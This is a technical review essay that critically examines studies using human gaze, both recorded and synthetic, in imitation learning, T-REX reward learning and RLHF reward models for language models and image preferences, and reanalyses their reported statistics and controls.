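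The paper reports an average improvement of 67.4% for videos and 53.7% for hands-on teaching. Those averages give a drop in loss from 0.036 to 0.021 as much weight as one from 0.678 to 0.046. Gaze cut total loss by about 91% with videos and 48% with hands-on teaching, a wider gap than in the paper's averages. People moving the robot's arm kept glancing at its gripper, much as people operating robot arms remotely did in Ishida and colleagues' study. In a pouring task, their gaze also shifted between objects 12 times as often as in the videos, partly because hands-on demonstrations took minutes instead of seconds.

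The study did not test the wrong gaze, but this matters less here than it would for a neural network. The gaze term only favours one object over another, so it has no obvious way to help unless it favours the right one. The study's weakness is its small scale, as it covers one placement on one table and used software that had already been given the objects to compare. A person could also have identified the right object by saying "bowl".

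### Learning a reward from ranked games

Saran and Short also added their coverage loss, which penalises a network for missing the places a player looked at, to a method called T-REX. T-REX learns a reward from recordings ranked from worst to best. A network r gives each game frame s a score, and the predicted chance that recording j is better than recording i is

exp(Σ r(s) over j) / [exp(Σ r(s) over i) + exp(Σ r(s) over j)]

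Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the ranking. A new player then learns by reinforcement learning, using the network's scores instead of the game's real scores. The rankings came from the games' own scores, so nobody had to judge which play was better.

With 30 minutes of recorded play per game, the coverage loss raised the final score in 15 of 20 games, lowered it in one and left four at zero. The mean gain was 390.4%, with a standard error of 203.5. A standard error estimates how much a mean would vary if researchers repeated the study with other similar games. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the mean, runs from −9% to 789%. The result is therefore compatible with no average benefit and with twice the reported one.

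Even that range is too narrow. The average excludes four games because a percentage gain from a score of zero is undefined, but the stated error seems to be based on all 20. Using 16 games raises the error to about 228 and widens the range to −56% to 837%.

Most of the spread comes from Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, a gain of 3,567%. Plain behavioural cloning scored 1,628 in that game with half as much data, so both versions of T-REX played it very poorly. Without Frostbite the mean gain is 177%, and the median over the 16 games is 71%.

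The gains are so uneven that the mean summarizes them poorly, so the wide error doesn't show that gaze had no effect. The count of 15 games looks like better evidence, but the doubt about tuning in Saran and Short's cloning results applies here too. If they chose among the nine weights by game score, a useless loss could still win 14 or 15 of the 16 games that didn't end in a tie.

The results with 300 minutes of play suggest considerable noise. The mean gain was similar (373.6%), but now it came mostly from Demon Attack, where ordinary T-REX's score fell from 3,846 points to 463 with ten times as much data. That drop turned a gain of 76% into one of 3,698%. Gains in Centipede and Phoenix became losses.

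Breakout is the most convincing case. Gaze raised the score from 46 to 387 with the smaller dataset and from 53 to 438 with the larger one. A blurring test on one example showed that the reward network trained with gaze relied on the ball, while the one trained without gaze did not. However, Saran and Short didn't repeat their motion-map control with T-REX, so marking whatever moves might have worked too.

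### Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers use reward learning on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r, by reducing

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then trains to raise that score. The choice doesn't show which sentence decided it, but gaze might.

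Recording every annotator's gaze would be expensive, so *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic gaze. Its method, GazeReward, runs each prompt and answer through a small network trained on gaze recordings of people reading. The network predicts measures such as total reading time (how long a reader would look at each word, including rereading). The reward model receives these predictions along with the text.

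GazeReward compares reward models that use gaze with a text-only baseline. With one version of Llama 3 as the reward model, adding gaze features raised accuracy at picking the preferred answer from 65.9% to 70.2% on the OASST1 dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on HelpSteer2. These are the best results of several variants, and they amount to about 18 more correct choices among 416 test pairs and 28 more among 364. But all 30 combinations of model, dataset and type of gaze feature beat text alone.

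The paper's largest figure, a 46.9% relative improvement for one model on a separate benchmark, is less impressive than it sounds because the model started below chance. Gaze raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 60.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it produces a better language model, or produces one more cheaply. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested this in two ways. One was to train language models with a GazeReward-style reward model. The other left the reward model alone and used synthetic gaze to divide its single score R among the words of the answer:

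rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ)

where tᵢ is the predicted reading time of word i (strictly, of a token, which may be part of a word). The total stays the same, so gaze has no say in which answer is better, only in which words get the credit. A separate reward model, not used in training, judged the results.

| Method | Steps to converge, OpenLLaMA | Final score, OpenLLaMA | Steps to converge, Mistral | Final score, Mistral |
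|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 41.4 | 1.09 | 53.4 | 1.21 |
| Gaze in the reward model | 28.3 | 1.19 | 29.2 | 1.10 |
| Reward divided by gaze | 22.3 | 1.22 | 30.6 | 1.16 |

Training with gaze was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as training without it, and the final scores were about equal, given margins of error of 0.08 to 0.31. With a different training algorithm, training with gaze was about 1.3 times as fast.

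It isn't clear that gaze caused the speed-up from dividing the reward. Chan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that dividing a reward by the reward model's own attention speeds up training, with no gaze involved. Galliamov and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to give every word an equal share. Their method may also produce nearly equal shares. In their table, the average gaze score is 0.27 for verbs and 0.01 for the word "to". If the formula used scores on that scale, a verb would receive only about 29% more reward than "to".

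### Spreading the reading time

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, adapted GazeReward to allow for the perceptual span, which reaches further right than left in English. They spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours along a bell curve, and let training set the curve's width on each side. On OASST1, this raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7% with one way of adding gaze to the text, but by less than 2 points with another.

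The 68.4% baseline comes from GazeReward with the reading times left where they were, so the comparison measures the effect of spreading those times, not the effect of adding synthetic gaze to text. The baseline also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over six training runs, compared with 1.6 after spreading.

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of spreading on a closely related model.

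| How they spread the reading time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2% |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% |
| Bell curve, fixed at four times wider on the right | 71.5% |
| Bell curve, learned width, same on both sides | 74.2% |
| Bell curve, learned width on each side | 74.8% |

The fixed curve with human-like proportions did worse than a symmetric one, which would be surprising if the gain came from imitating human readers. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve even spread further to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading also steadies training, because a single badly predicted reading time then has less influence. That explanation fits the table better than the perceptual span does, and it would apply to any noisy number attached to each word.

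None of the main experiments in GazeReward and the two studies that built on it replaced the reading times with ones from a different text. The choice of control matters because reading time depends heavily on a word's length and frequency, so a reward model given word lengths instead of predicted gaze might gain just as much.

### Can gaze computed from the text add anything?

The main objection to these methods is about information. Synthetic gaze is a function of the text, and the reward model already has the text. If h is the gaze predictor, then

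P(choice | text, h(text)) = P(choice | text)

The predicted gaze adds no information about which answer the annotator chose beyond what is already in the text. Suppose an annotator skips the last paragraph of an answer and so misses a false claim in it. A gaze recording could show that the annotator skipped the paragraph, but the predictor gives it the same reading times whether or not the annotator read it.

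The equation describes an ideal model that extracts all the information in the text, and real reward models extract much less. A model that predicts house prices from a few examples may do better when given floor area as well as length and width, because it doesn't have to learn to multiply them. GazeReward trained on about 6,000 to 6,600 pairs, and it might be hard to learn from so few which words tend to need effort. The gaze predictor had already learned this from other people's eye movements.

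This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the method can claim, because the gain would come from a convenient summary of the text rather than from anything about the person who judged it. It also requires an explanation of how predictors with 17.5 or 125 million parameters could give a model with 8 billion useful information about words. Another possibility is that the extra input helps by disturbing training in a useful way, as irrelevant cues did in Shrestha and colleagues' tests of visual question answering.

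If synthetic gaze makes up for scarce data, as the reply suggests, its advantage over text alone should shrink as the number of preference pairs grows. Lee and colleagues could have checked this on their third dataset, which has about 62,000 usable pairs. Spreading raised accuracy there from 65.7% to 74.2%, but with no text-only model for comparison, the result can't show whether the advantage shrank.

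### Recording people as they read answers

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) recorded gaze while people made the kind of judgement that reward models learn from. Twenty-four people read two answers to a prompt, one after the other, and chose the better one. The prompts and answers came from OASST1.

People spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers, by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in roughly 58% of pairs. Word length doesn't explain this, because the preferred answers had longer words, which normally take more time to read. Answer length might explain it, because the preferred answers were also much longer and people may skim long texts.

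When the researchers repeated the comparison with synthetic gaze, the difference in reading time shrank to 0.12 standard deviations. On pairs where the annotations were unanimous, the difference was 0.26 with recorded gaze and a non-significant 0.09 with synthetic gaze. So the recordings seem to contain information about answer quality that the predictor mostly misses, as one would expect if the information objection is right.

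The "preferred" and "rejected" labels were OASST1's original ones, not the choices of the people whose eyes were tracked. The results therefore show that people read worse answers more slowly, but not that a reader's gaze reveals that reader's own preference.

A few studies have tuned language models with recorded gaze using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. According to Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues' *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (2026), Kiegeland and colleagues used eye tracking in 2024 to build such pairs for the task of writing text with a particular sentiment. Bondar, Reich and Jäger's *AlEYEgnment* (2025) added recorded and synthetic gaze to the training itself and reported better results at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Both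 tasks are very different from choosing between two chatbot answers. Grammar in particular has agreed right answers, so success at judging it is weak evidence that gaze helps a model learn preferences.

### Watching people choose between images

Papadopoulos and colleagues did connect people's gaze to their own choices. Thirty volunteers each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, with the prompt and both images on screen together. They pressed a key for the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The tracker's average error was 0.76 degrees, which would be a problem on a small game frame but matters little for telling which of two large images someone is looking at.

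For most of the trial, people divided their gaze about evenly between the images. About a second before the key press, their gaze began to shift toward the image they chose, and by the time they pressed the key they were looking at it around 80% of the time.

| Gaze data used | Accuracy at predicting the choice |
|---|---|
| Last fixation only | 76% |
| All features | 75.1% |
| All features except the last fixation | 67.6% |
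| Guessing | 50% |

The last fixation mostly repeats the label, because people look at the image they have decided on and then press the key for it. When the two disagree, the key press is the better record of their choice. The last fixation would give the wrong label in 24% of trials if it replaced the key press. If the errors are equally common in both directions, it carries only about a fifth as much information as the key press, and the remaining features carry about a tenth. Papadopoulos and colleagues call learning preferences from gaze without labels premature, since people's choice shows in their gaze barely a second before they report it.

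The other features give a little more information about how people chose. People spent slightly longer on the chosen image (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often. But these features still only indicate which image was chosen, which the label already records. A reward model lacks the reason for the choice, such as a hand with six fingers. Data on where people looked within the image might supply that reason, but the researchers did not analyse this.

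### Gaze as a sign of confidence

People can give the same label whether they have a firm preference or almost none. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people looked back and forth between the images more when they were unsure, switching 0.38 times per second in low-confidence trials and 0.31 times per second in high-confidence ones. The number of switches distinguished high confidence from medium or low confidence with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for response time and 55.0% for always answering "not high".

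The label doesn't contain this information, so providing it is a better use of gaze than predicting the choice. The researchers suggest giving confident judgements more weight in training, removing uncertain ones, or sending them for a second opinion.

A developer could also ask people how confident they are in their choices. The study did this with one extra key press and trained the gaze model to predict the ratings, so by this measure the model can't do better than the ratings themselves. Gaze would be useful where asking is impractical, or if people's ratings predicted poorly whether they would choose the same image again. The study didn't test how well the ratings predict repeat choices.

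Removing uncertain judgements also discards useful information. People are often unsure because the two images are about equally good, and a reward model should learn to give such images similar scores. If developers keep only the confident choices, the model trains mostly on easy comparisons. Treating an uncertain choice as, say, a 60% preference would preserve the information that the images are close in quality. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not train a reward model, so it is not yet known whether an 11-point advantage over guessing is enough to make any of these schemes worthwhile.
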